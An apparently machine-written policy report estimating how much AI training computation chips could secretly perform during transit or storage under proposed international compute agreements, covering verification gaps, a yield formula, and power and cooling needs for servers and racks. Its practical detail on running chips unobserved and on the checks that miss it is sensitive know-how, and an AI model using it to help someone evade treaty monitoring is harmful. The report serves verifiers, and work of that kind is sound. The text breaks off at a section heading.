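# How much AI computation undetected chip operation during transit or storage could yield

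## How time in transit or storage turns into computation

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators running for months. Because accelerators are expensive and only a few firms can make them, most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development rely on monitoring the hardware. States would declare where their accelerators are, inspectors would watch those sites, and training above a set amount of computation would need permission or be illegal.

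Under any such agreement, the chips will sometimes be away from monitored sites. Trucks carry them between data centres, ships bring new servers from the factory, and warehouses store them until a building is ready. The holder is the state or company that has the chips between two monitored sites, and the verifier is the inspectorate or other party that needs assurance that nobody ran them. A custody gap is a period in transit or storage when no verifier observes the chips directly. A holder who can supply electricity, cooling and host servers (the processors, memory, storage and power supplies that an accelerator needs to run) could run the chips during the gap and still deliver all of them on schedule.

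Searches of the published literature, repeated in October 2026, found no estimate of how much computation a holder could get by running chips undetected during transit or storage. However, draft agreements state when chips would move and how much computation the agreements would forbid, and chip specifications give the chips' speed. The totals below are this report's own calculations from those published inputs, and readers can redo them with other assumptions.

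### Why an agreement would move chips and switch them off

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer one of the fullest draft texts. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, and their draft has the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how large a training run may be. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, and the draft sets three limits:

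- The Monitored Threshold is 10²² FLOP. A larger training run needs approval from inspectors before it starts, and they may follow it as it goes.
- The Strict Post-training Threshold is 10²³ FLOP. Nobody may put more than this into the further training of a finished model, or into any training of a model older than the agreement.
- The Strict Threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody may train any model with more.

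Inspectors can check those limits only on chips they can find, so Article V requires any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 SXM accelerator, 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in the same building exceed the threshold. Chips count as a set if they are physically together, even if they are not connected, so read literally, the rule also covers a crate of 24 H100s.

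States would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors added, but smaller groups of chips might have to move to a bigger site, where their owners would keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect that consolidating the chips could take longer than finding them, because states may first have to build more data-centre space. The chips would need to be stored in the meantime. New accelerators would also be in transit, and under Article VI, inspectors would track each one from the factory until it is installed at a declared site. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so they would accumulate in storage too.

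Article VII requires owners to power off chips when the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what the hardware is doing. Inspectors or another approved mechanism must continually verify that the chips stay off. This could be common in the early years. The paper suggests that chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, so verification would likely need either inspectors permanently on site or chips that stay off until better technology arrives. Drawing on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, it gives two to five years for robust monitoring built into the chips and, optimistically, one or two for retrofitting chips already being tracked. Powered-off accelerators might therefore sit in storage for years, and any lapse in verification would open a custody gap.

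The draft requires a state to give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer and to get approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate. Inspectors get the opportunity to observe the move, and when chips cross a border, the sender and the receiver coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the inspectorate. Emergency transfers can go ahead without the advance notice. In principle, then, an inspector could accompany nearly every consignment (a batch of chips that travels or waits in storage together). But the transfer clause covers where the chips go and who receives them, and does not mention whether they ran on the way.

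*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals, treats shutdown as the reliable fallback when every other check leaves doubt, because every chip sits in a controlled facility where the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. A shipment in transit has no such point, and its holder decides where to plug it in. The argument for shutdown therefore doesn't apply to chips that run in transit and then arrive. The review does discuss transport, but as an opportunity to remove chips from the regime permanently, which it says gets easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

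### What earlier proposals check on the way

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, came closest to a plan for monitoring chips in transit. He adapted methods that nuclear inspectors already use to show that such a system was possible, but said he was not recommending it. His hypothetical treaty allows data-centre chips to be in production, data-centre, storage or destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. The time limit alone caps how long a chip could run undetected on each trip. Vehicles would have GPS devices and security, and video surveillance would cover the whole trip. At data centres and storage sites, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Sites might also have to keep each chip for a minimum period between receipt and dispatch, so that an operator could not always claim that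 the requested chip had just left.

Baker also considered that somebody might use a chip store as a data centre. He proposed checking the building against its declared design and searching it for undeclared items. This is the closest the literature comes to a check for secret chip use in storage, though he did not estimate how much computation such use would produce. He also suggested that a treaty could make owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to supervised destruction. That would increase the opportunity for secret use by creating some of the longest storage periods of all.

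Other proposals put more emphasis on records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chain of custody as a record of who is responsible for each chip, which makes the latest holder accountable if the chip disappears. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want the record to cover both who controls each chip and how it is used, and they warn that without credible checks the system risks being symbolic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting.

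The nuclear comparison is weaker here. An inspector who weighs plutonium at both ends of a trip learns whether any went missing, which is the danger. Counting chips and checking their serial numbers at both ends would not reveal whether they had run in between, because computing changes neither and its product is a file on a disk.

Random audits have the same problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that auditors need not check every chip, because a frontier training run uses so many that a sample would probably turn up evidence of diversion. Baker calculates that if a violation involves M of N chips, and M is a small share of N, an inspector has to examine about 2.3 × N/M chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. This works for chips that are missing during the inspection. But if a chip ran for two weeks and was returned before the inspector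 arrived, no sample size will expose it unless the chip itself carries some trace of having run.

Remote location checks reveal even less about chips in transit or storage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with its cryptographic key, and the delay limits how far away it can be. The method works only after the chip has been installed and networked. A chip cannot reply during shipping and warehousing, and Avellar and Grunewald say the method would miss any diversion in transit. It also cannot distinguish a chip in a crate from one running on an isolated network, because neither replies.

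To check equipment in transit, Avellar and Grunewald rely on carrier tracking data, bills of lading and warehouse receiving reports. They rate these checks low in effectiveness because people can forge documents. They also describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, which alleges that inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied labels. They recommend testing whether the equipment works. This is awkward in storage where all equipment must stay off, because the test requires a supervised exception to the rule it is meant to help enforce.

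The more technical proposals mostly concern chips already in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes cameras inside data centres to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features on the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and power sensors. One goal is to show that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. But taps and power sensors are of little help in monitoring a server in a box. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could still be used there, though Baker, Kulp and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear.

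A verifier could measure the computation done during a trip directly by reading a counter inside the chip before and after. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such design, by Petrie, in which small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each keep a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. The paper ranks on-chip metering as the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals, so for now a verifier has to estimate from outside the chip, starting with how much computation the chips could have done.

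### The formula

The amount of computation follows from four quantities:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

running time = custody gap − set-up time

The number of chips is the number the holder can run, measured in H100-equivalents. If a warehouse contains 10,000 accelerators but has power and host servers for only 500, the formula uses 500. Power is often the easiest of these constraints to quantify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip, so running one chip for a day takes about 24 kilowatt-hours.

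Peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts FLOP either as the 16-bit equivalent or as the operations performed, whichever is higher. Eight-bit operations therefore count in full, so a holder who trains in 8-bit format reaches each threshold in half the time. The measure of capacity instead multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 counts as one H100-equivalent in either format.

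Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Accelerators sometimes wait for data from memory or from each other, and a poor network between servers lowers the share further. The default here is 40% of peak 16-bit speed. One H100-equivalent running for an hour (a chip-hour) then yields 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a chip-day yields about 3.42 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

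Set-up time covers unpacking, installing and testing at the start of the gap, and dismantling and repacking at the end. If it is longer than the gap, the yield is zero. Suppose nobody observes 1,000 chips for ten days, and set-up takes three of them. The remaining seven days give 7,000 chip-days, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to pass the Strict Post-training Threshold. If the verifier cuts the gap to five days, only two days of running remain, and the total falls by more than two-thirds, to 6.8 × 10²² FLOP. The most useful property of the formula for a verifier is that shortening a gap always reduces the yield more than proportionally. The effect is strongest when the gap is already not much longer than the set-up time.

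This method can be checked against a worked example in the draft, which estimates how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may stay unmonitored, would need to reach the thresholds. The example assumes 8-bit format and 50% utilisation. Each chip peaks at about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 16 chips at half speed perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher and would take two years. Both results match Scher and colleagues' figures.

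With a 16-bit format and 40% utilisation, the same 16 chips do 6.33 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They need 18.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft's assumptions give 2.5 times as much computation per chip-hour, because its number format doubles the output and its higher utilisation multiplies it by another 1.25.

The choice between the two figures depends on the verifier's purpose. The lower figure is the better guess at what a holder would really get, because Scher and colleagues call their own parameters "realistic but optimistic" and a makeshift installation in a warehouse will probably do worse than a proper data centre. A cautious verifier who wants to know the most that a holder could have done should multiply every total by 2.5, or divide every duration by 2.5.

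### Yardsticks

A total in FLOP means little without a threshold to compare it with. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they reviewed state thresholds. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025). The strictest would ban training outright starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two most permissive would ban it starting at 10²⁷ FLOP.

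The table compares these limits with the training computation of four models. It uses Scher and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are rougher outside estimates. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| FLOP | Limit or model | Chip-days (16-bit, 40%) | Chip-days (8-bit, 50%) |
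|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts: Scher and colleagues | 293 | 117 |
| 10²³ | Ban on post-training: Scher and colleagues | 2,930 | 1,170 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training: Scher and colleagues | 29,300 | 11,700 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 117,000 | 46,800 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B | 146,000 | 58,500 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban on training: Al Ramiah and colleagues. Licence needed: Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 293,000 | 117,000 |
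| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 585,000 | 234,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 14.6 million | 5.8 million |
| 10²⁷ | Ban on training: Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 29.3 million | 11.7 million |

Doubling the number of chips halves the time needed for a given amount of computation. The Strict Threshold of 29,300 chip-days can be reached by running 16 chips for five years, 1,000 chips for a month, or 10,000 chips for three days. Under the most permissive bans, the same 10,000 chips would have to run for eight years to reach the limit. Because the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, whether a custody gap is dangerous depends heavily on which limit is used.

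Two of the four proposals also limit computing speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and forbid anything above 10¹⁹, and Aguirre's two limits are each ten times higher. Miotti and colleagues' limits correspond to roughly 100 and 10,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed. A large enough consignment would break a speed limit in its first second of running, so keeping the gap short would not prevent a violation.

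The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored all year, which gives a baseline for judging custody gaps. A cluster of that size running continuously produces 5,840 chip-days a year, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the default assumptions and 5 × 10²³ at the draft's own. The owner may not lawfully put all of it into one large run, but no inspector is there to check. Scher and colleagues judge that what 16 chips can do in a realistic time is probably an acceptable risk. A custody gap that yields much less than such a cluster does in a year adds little to a risk they already accept, at least if such gaps are rare.

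Much of the existing work on verification addresses larger violations. In a rough calculation of inspection costs, Baker assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. If those were H100s at 40% utilisation, they would produce between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for multiple months. The smallest reading of that, 2,000 chips for two months, is 120,000 chip-days and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the Strict Threshold. Inspectors who tuned their methods to violations of that size could miss a consignment that broke the strictest of the four agreements.

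Chip-days on different chips can be added together only if the chips work on the same model, because each threshold applies to a single training run. Servers in one room can do that through a fast network. Servers in separate trucks would have to exchange their progress over a slower link or pass on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which other chips can continue. Otherwise, a thousand small consignments would produce a thousand small training runs, each of which may fall below every threshold in the table.

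## One server or one rack in a storeroom for two weeks

Computation from different chips counts toward the same total only if the chips work on the same model, so the simplest case is a shipment that is already one machine. It could be a server with eight H100s, or a GB200 or GB300 NVL72, a rack in which 72 newer NVIDIA accelerators act as a single computer. Either could wait in a storeroom for two weeks because a data hall isn't ready or a customs form is missing.

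### What the holder has to add

Accelerators travel in several forms, and the form decides what else the holder needs before any of them can run.

- Loose modules. An H100 SXM is a bare module that draws up to 700 watts and has no fan, power supply or plug that fits an ordinary computer. It needs a baseboard, the large circuit board that connects eight of them, and then everything a baseboard needs.
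- Plug-in cards. NVIDIA (2023) also makes the H100 as a card for a standard expansion slot. The card draws 350 watts and has a heat sink but no fan, so it relies on the server to blow air over it. The holder must supply a server with free slots, strong fans and enough power. Such servers are ordinary products: QCT (2025), a server maker, offers one that takes eight cards of up to 600 watts each.
- Eight-chip baseboards. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives the weight of a full baseboard as 24 kilograms and its typical draw as 5,600 watts. The board includes the switches that link its eight accelerators, but the holder must add a matching chassis with processors, main memory, drives, fans and power supplies.
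- Complete servers. The DGX H100 from NVIDIA has all of those parts inside, and it comes with power cords and the software already installed. The holder adds electricity and cool air. Network cables are not included, but a single server doesn't need them.
- Compute trays. A GB300 rack has 18 of these thin drawers, each with four accelerators and two processors. A tray has no power supply of its own. It takes 50-volt current from a metal bar at the back of the rack, and its chips need liquid cooling, so the holder must have the rest of a rack or build a substitute.
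- Complete racks. These include the trays, the switches between them, the power converters and the internal pipework. The holder adds a heavy electrical supply, coolant, a unit to pump it and somewhere for the heat to go.

When chips are stored as modules, cards or baseboards, a verifier can also count the host equipment needed to run them. A warehouse with 500 baseboards and no compatible chassis can yield no computation. This check doesn't work for complete servers and racks, because they already include the host equipment.

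Spare trays are easy to overlook. Lenovo advises customers to keep at least 2% extra on site for repairs. A data centre with 10,000 trays that followed this advice would have at least 200 spares in storage, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Two trays are enough to exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities.

### Eight H100s for fourteen days

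The DGX H100 weighs 130 kilograms, or 170 in its packaging (NVIDIA, 2024), and is about the size of a large suitcase. It draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, slightly less than a typical 11-kilowatt home charger for an electric car. It runs on 200 to 240 volts, so in an American office it would need a heavier circuit than the wall sockets use.

The server draws power through six supplies of 3.3 kilowatts each. It starts only if at least three of them work, and it is designed to run on four, with two in reserve. For data centres, NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* requires at least three separate power sources, so that four supplies stay live if one source fails. A holder who saves checkpoints can accept an occasional crash and skip that precaution.

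Cooling needs more thought than power does. At 80% fan speed the server moves about half a cubic metre of air a second, and at full load that air leaves roughly 16°C warmer than it entered. The incoming air must stay below 30°C. In a closed storeroom of 100 cubic metres, the server would warm the air from 20°C to 30°C in about two minutes if nothing else absorbed the heat. Walls and shelves would slow the warming but couldn't keep the room below 30°C for two weeks. The room therefore needs about 11 kilowatts of air conditioning or a steady flow of cool outside air. Both are common, and NVIDIA lists offices and schools among the places where the server may be installed.

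The server can train without any outside network because the training text fits on its own data drives. The drives hold about 30 terabytes, and two trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) take up about four terabytes.

Eight chips running for 14 days give 112 chip-days, or 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If unpacking and repacking take one day, the total is 3.6 × 10²¹. The cautious assumptions of 8-bit format and 50% utilisation raise the full two-week total to 9.6 × 10²¹, still just below the Monitored Threshold of 10²². Eight H100s are also half of what the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. The owner of a single server could run it all year without an inspector, so a two-week custody gap doesn't let the holder do anything the agreement would otherwise prevent.

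### What that much computation has produced

Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a public codebase for training a small chatbot from scratch, is designed for this machine. Early in 2026 Karpathy reported that eight H100s could train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, in about three hours. That is 24 chip-hours, or 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the default utilisation. Two weeks is enough time for about 112 such runs.

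Larger models take longer. *SmolLM2* (Allal et al., 2025) describes a family of small language models. The smallest has 135 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on two trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run needed about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take the server six days. The next largest has 360 million parameters and was trained on four trillion tokens. That run needed about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take the server a month. Both models are small enough to run on a phone and are far less capable than a model like gpt-oss-120B.

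A holder would get more from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) is the best-known low-compute example. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Combined with a method for controlling how long it reasons, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about seven chip-hours, or 10¹⁹ FLOP. Our server could complete nearly 400 such runs in two weeks.

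But the seven chip-hours of fine-tuning mostly brought out ability the model already had. Qwen's developers had trained the original model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 350,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness of any threshold that counts only new computation, whether the chips are in a storeroom or a monitored data centre.

Memory also limits the server. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold its value, its latest correction and the running averages used to calculate the next one. The eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, enough for around 40 billion parameters with no memory to spare. The server could still adapt a bigger model by freezing most of the parameters or by keeping some of the data in its slower main memory. It could not comfortably retrain the whole of DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion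 parameters would not fit in the H100s' memory even at one byte each.

### Seventy-two accelerators for fourteen days

NVIDIA rates the GB200 rack at 360 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros, which ordinary training rarely uses. At 16 bits the speed is half that, 180 × 10¹⁵, which makes the rack equivalent to 182 H100s. Lenovo's 16-bit rating for the GB300 rack gives the same result. The GB300 is newer and has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which matter more for running a model than for training one.

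The table compares the two machines. The totals and times are calculations from the manufacturers' ratings and assume that nothing interrupts the run.

| | Eight-H100 server | GB200 or GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 8 | 182 |
| Accelerator memory | 0.64 terabytes | 13.4 (GB200) or 20 (GB300) terabytes |
| Power | 10.2 kW | 120 to 140 kW |
| FLOP in 14 days (16-bit, 40%) | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10²² |
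| FLOP in 14 days (8-bit, 50%) | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Time to 10²² FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | 37 days | 1.6 days |
| Time to 10²³ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | 1 year | 16 days |
| Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | 10 years | 161 days |

Under the default assumptions, the rack passes the Monitored Threshold on the second day and is just short of the Strict Post-training Threshold after two weeks. Under the cautious assumptions, it passes the Strict Post-training Threshold in six and a half days.

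By its developers' estimate, training the largest SmolLM2 model from scratch took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $250,000. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. It did better than similar-sized models from Meta and Alibaba, but it is still small. A rack would take 16 to 18 days to repeat the run.

Again, the holder gets further by improving an existing model. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours in all on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but slower links between chips. Most of that time went into R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner. Training R1 itself took about 41,000 chip-hours, or 1,700 chip-days, equivalent to a little over nine days on the rack.

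Nine days is a rough figure because reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used, spends much of its time generating answers, and chips differ in how well they do that. The holder would also need a base model as good as DeepSeek's, training data, and people who know how to run the training. At 16 bytes a parameter, a model of R1's size takes 10.7 terabytes of memory, which fits in a GB200 rack but not in a server. The rack's built-in switches connect all 72 accelerators, so the holder wouldn't have to build a network.

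This is the more worrying result for a verifier. One rack cannot train a strong model from scratch in two weeks, but it might be able to repeat the final stage of training that made R1 one of the best open models of early 2025. At default utilisation, that stage comes to about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the draft's limit on post-training.

### Getting coolant into a rack and heat out of it

An air-cooled server can run as soon as someone plugs it in, but a GB200 or GB300 rack also needs liquid cooling. According to QCT, liquid removes about 115 kilowatts of the GB200 rack's heat and air removes 17. Lenovo gives nearly the same split for the GB300, 118 and 18. The liquid runs through cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks that sit on the chips. Network parts, drives and some power electronics depend on fans.

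The flow that the rack needs depends on the temperature of the incoming coolant. Lenovo's guide specifies 59 litres a minute at 25°C, 89 at 35°C and 177 at 45°C, the maximum. These figures are consistent with each other, because 118 kilowatts of heat would bring the water out at about 54°C in each case. A modest pump is therefore enough if the water is cool, but water at 45°C needs three times the flow and eight times the pressure that water at 25°C does.

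NVIDIA describes the usual arrangement, in which a coolant distribution unit pumps coolant through the rack and passes the heat to the building's separate water loop. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists one unit that fits inside the rack and can remove 200 kilowatts, and another that stands beside a row of racks and can remove 1,350 kilowatts. Both need building water, and a storeroom is unlikely to have enough.

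Some units use air instead, like a large car radiator. Supermicro (2025) sells 180 and 240 kilowatt versions that it says need no water from the building. QCT sells a smaller one that it claims can cool a whole GB200 rack, although the unit is rated for 75 kilowatts and the rack puts 115 into its coolant. The claim may still hold in a cool room, because the rating is for coolant 10°C warmer than the room and a radiator removes more heat as that difference grows. With a 15°C difference, the unit should remove about 115 kilowatts, so with coolant at the 45°C limit the room could be as warm as 30°C.

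But a radiator in a storeroom only moves the heat from the rack to the room. Removing 132 kilowatts with air that warms by 15°C takes more than seven cubic metres of air a second, about 14 times what the server's fans move. The storeroom would need big openings and big fans, or the radiator would have to be outdoors.

Lenovo also ships the rack without water and with pressurised nitrogen in the pipes. One reason is that a rack filled with deionised water must stay above 5°C, while an empty one tolerates −40°C. Vertiv's *CoolChip 1-Phase Fluid Network In-Rack Manifold* (2024), a manual for the pipework that feeds the trays, likewise describes a nitrogen charge of 14 pounds per square inch (about one atmosphere above normal) that the installer has to vent.

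To start the rack, technicians then let out the nitrogen, connect the hoses and fill the loop with treated water or a mixture of water and glycol. They bleed trapped air through a valve at the top, check flow and pressure, and look for leaks before they turn on the power. For a related server, Lenovo requires nearly bacteria-free water, a 50-micron filter and chemicals to prevent corrosion and microbial growth. Before moving the rack again in its original state, the holder would have to drain it and put the nitrogen back.

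None of this takes heavy machinery. For service work on the loop, Lenovo's *Installation guidelines* call for a nitrogen cylinder, hoses for draining and filling, a spill kit and a lift for the heavy trays. Replacing a GB300 manifold also takes an air compressor, a cordless pump and two 30-litre containers, one for fresh coolant and one for waste. Two or three trained people could bring everything but the lift in a van. A verifier should therefore assume that refilling would delay the run by days, and not count on it to stop the run. The distribution unit is harder to get at short notice, so it is worth asking whether a storage site has one.

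The time needed to fill, test, drain and repack the rack is a guess. If it takes four days in all, the rack runs for the other ten and yields 6.2 × 10²² FLOP, six times the Monitored Threshold. If the custody gap lasted five days instead of 14, the same work would leave one day of running and 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a month's output from the server.

A nitrogen charge might also help the verifier. An inspector could record the pressure when the rack leaves and check it on arrival. A normal reading would be weak evidence by itself, because recharging is part of ordinary maintenance. A numbered seal on the valve would strengthen that evidence.

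### Would an ordinary building have enough power?

For the server, almost certainly. For the rack it depends on the building and on what else is running there.

NVIDIA lists the GB200 rack's power draw as about 120 kilowatts, while QCT's two cooling figures add up to 132. For the GB300 rack, Lenovo lists 135 kilowatts with peaks of 155, and GIGABYTE lists up to 140. Pumps, fans and air conditioning draw additional power.

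A small American commercial building might have a three-phase supply of 400 amps at 208 volts, which can deliver 144 kilowatts. Electrical codes generally allow only 80% of that, or 115 kilowatts, for a continuous load. The server would use 9% of this limit, but the rack alone would exceed it. A 600-amp supply raises the limit to 173 kilowatts, enough for the rack and its cooling if the building uses little other power, as might be the case in a half-empty warehouse but not in a busy supermarket.

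An electrician would also have to install outlets for the GB300 rack. The rack has six or eight power shelves, which convert mains electricity to the 50 volts the trays use, and each shelf has its own 60-amp industrial plug. Installing the matching outlets, at least six of them, would take a day or two, and the holder can have this done before the rack arrives.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 100 kilowatts is a normal load for a mid-sized commercial customer, and that there are millions of such customers. One rack draws only slightly more. Over two weeks it would use about 45,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American household uses in four years, while the server would use about 3,400. But anyone inside the building would notice the rack's noise, which Lenovo estimates at 92 decibels behind the rack, about as loud as a petrol lawnmower.

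The newer GB200 rack is also more efficient than the server, doing 23 times as much work on about 13 times as much power. A verifier who estimates computation from electricity use therefore has to know which generation of chip is running. The rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent would understate the GB200 rack's computation by about a quarter.

### The rack that started shipping in August

The next generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, as HotHardware reported that month in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. A rack still has 72 accelerator packages. Earlier coverage often called it NVL144 because NVIDIA at first counted the two chips in each package separately.

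When NVIDIA announced the rack in March 2025, it advertised a peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second for training, about as much as 600 H100s. Real runs may achieve less. At 50% utilisation, the rack would pass 10²² FLOP in under five hours and 10²³ in two days. Two weeks would yield 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and reaching the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ would take 19 days. A GB200 rack would need 64 days to reach it in 8-bit format at the same utilisation.

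Cooling also gets harder. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* puts the cooling parts at about $50,000 for a GB300 rack and $56,000 for a Vera Rubin one. The extra cost is no obstacle for a machine that sells for millions. The larger problem for a holder is that each generation produces more heat per rack, so fewer ordinary buildings can run one.

### What two weeks are worth

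A limit on transit time, like the one in Baker's hypothetical treaty, should depend on which hardware is in transit. At the default assumptions, a server can run for 37 days before it reaches 10²² FLOP, a GB200 rack for 39 hours, and a Vera Rubin rack for less than a day. A blanket limit of two weeks would be stricter than necessary for the server and far too loose for either rack.

The output can also be compared with that of the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A server running in storage for two weeks produces 2% of that cluster's annual output, and a GB200 rack produces 44%. One two-week gap in monitoring a year might be tolerable, but a holder who moves a rack every month would pass the cluster's annual output in the third month.

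The rack is 23 times as fast as the server, and it can also hold and retrain models that do not fit in the server. A holder can run the server almost anywhere with a strong circuit and an air conditioner, but must start preparing a site for the rack before it arrives. For single machines, a verifier can therefore largely ignore stored H100 servers and focus on racks, starting with whether the storage site has the power and cooling to run one.

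## Containers powered during an ocean crossing

Chips in a storeroom can use the building's electricity, but chips in transit need a portable power source or power from the vehicle, and they can run only for as long as the trip lasts.

### Which trips last long enough

*A Guide to International Freight Transit Times from Asia to USA* (2026), from the freight forwarder Dimerco, gives typical times by air and sea. The *Ocean Timeliness Indicator* (2026), from the freight forwarder Flexport, uses the company's own shipments to measure the time from when cargo is ready at the factory to when it leaves the destination port. The road and rail figures below are rough estimates. The road figure assumes one driver covering 800 kilometres a day.

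| Mode | Trip | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Air, flight only | Shanghai to Los Angeles | 12–14 hours |
| Air, airport to airport | Taiwan to US West Coast | 1–4 days |
| Air, door to door | China to US | 5–8 days |
| Road | Los Angeles to New York | 5–6 days |
| Rail | China to Europe | about 2 weeks |
| Sea, port to port | Taiwan to US West Coast | 14–22 days |
| Sea, port to port | Taiwan to US East and Gulf Coasts | 30–42 days |
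| Sea, factory to leaving destination port | China to US West Coast | 37.6 days |
| Sea, factory to leaving destination port | China to US East Coast | 66.1 days |

Only sea freight keeps chips in transit for several weeks. Rail comes closest, but ordinary freight wagons have no electrical supply, and a truck would have to carry a generator.

Electrical power limits computation in the air more than flight time does. According to STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?*, Dimerco recently moved 320 server racks, which took the main decks of several Boeing 747 freighters. If those were GB200 racks and all ran for a 14-hour flight, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the Strict Threshold. But they would need about 42 megawatts, and a cargo jet generates well under one.

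Most accelerators travel by air. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that aircraft carried more than two-thirds of AI-related trade by value in 2025. Dimerco told STAT Times that accelerators and assembled racks go by air, while cabling and empty racks can go by sea. A full rack costs close to $4 million, and a two-day delay in opening a data centre can cost millions more, so few owners would wait three weeks to save on freight. A verifier could therefore ask why a consignment of accelerators is on a ship. That question would be less useful if an agreement kept chips switched off for years, because honest owners would be in no hurry either.

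Late arrival is also weak evidence, because an extra week at sea or in port is ordinary. Flexport's figure for the US East Coast rose from 59.5 to 66.1 days in one weekly update in August 2026.

The calculations below assume a crossing of 21 days, near the top of the range from Taiwan to the West Coast.

### Two servers on a refrigerated-container socket

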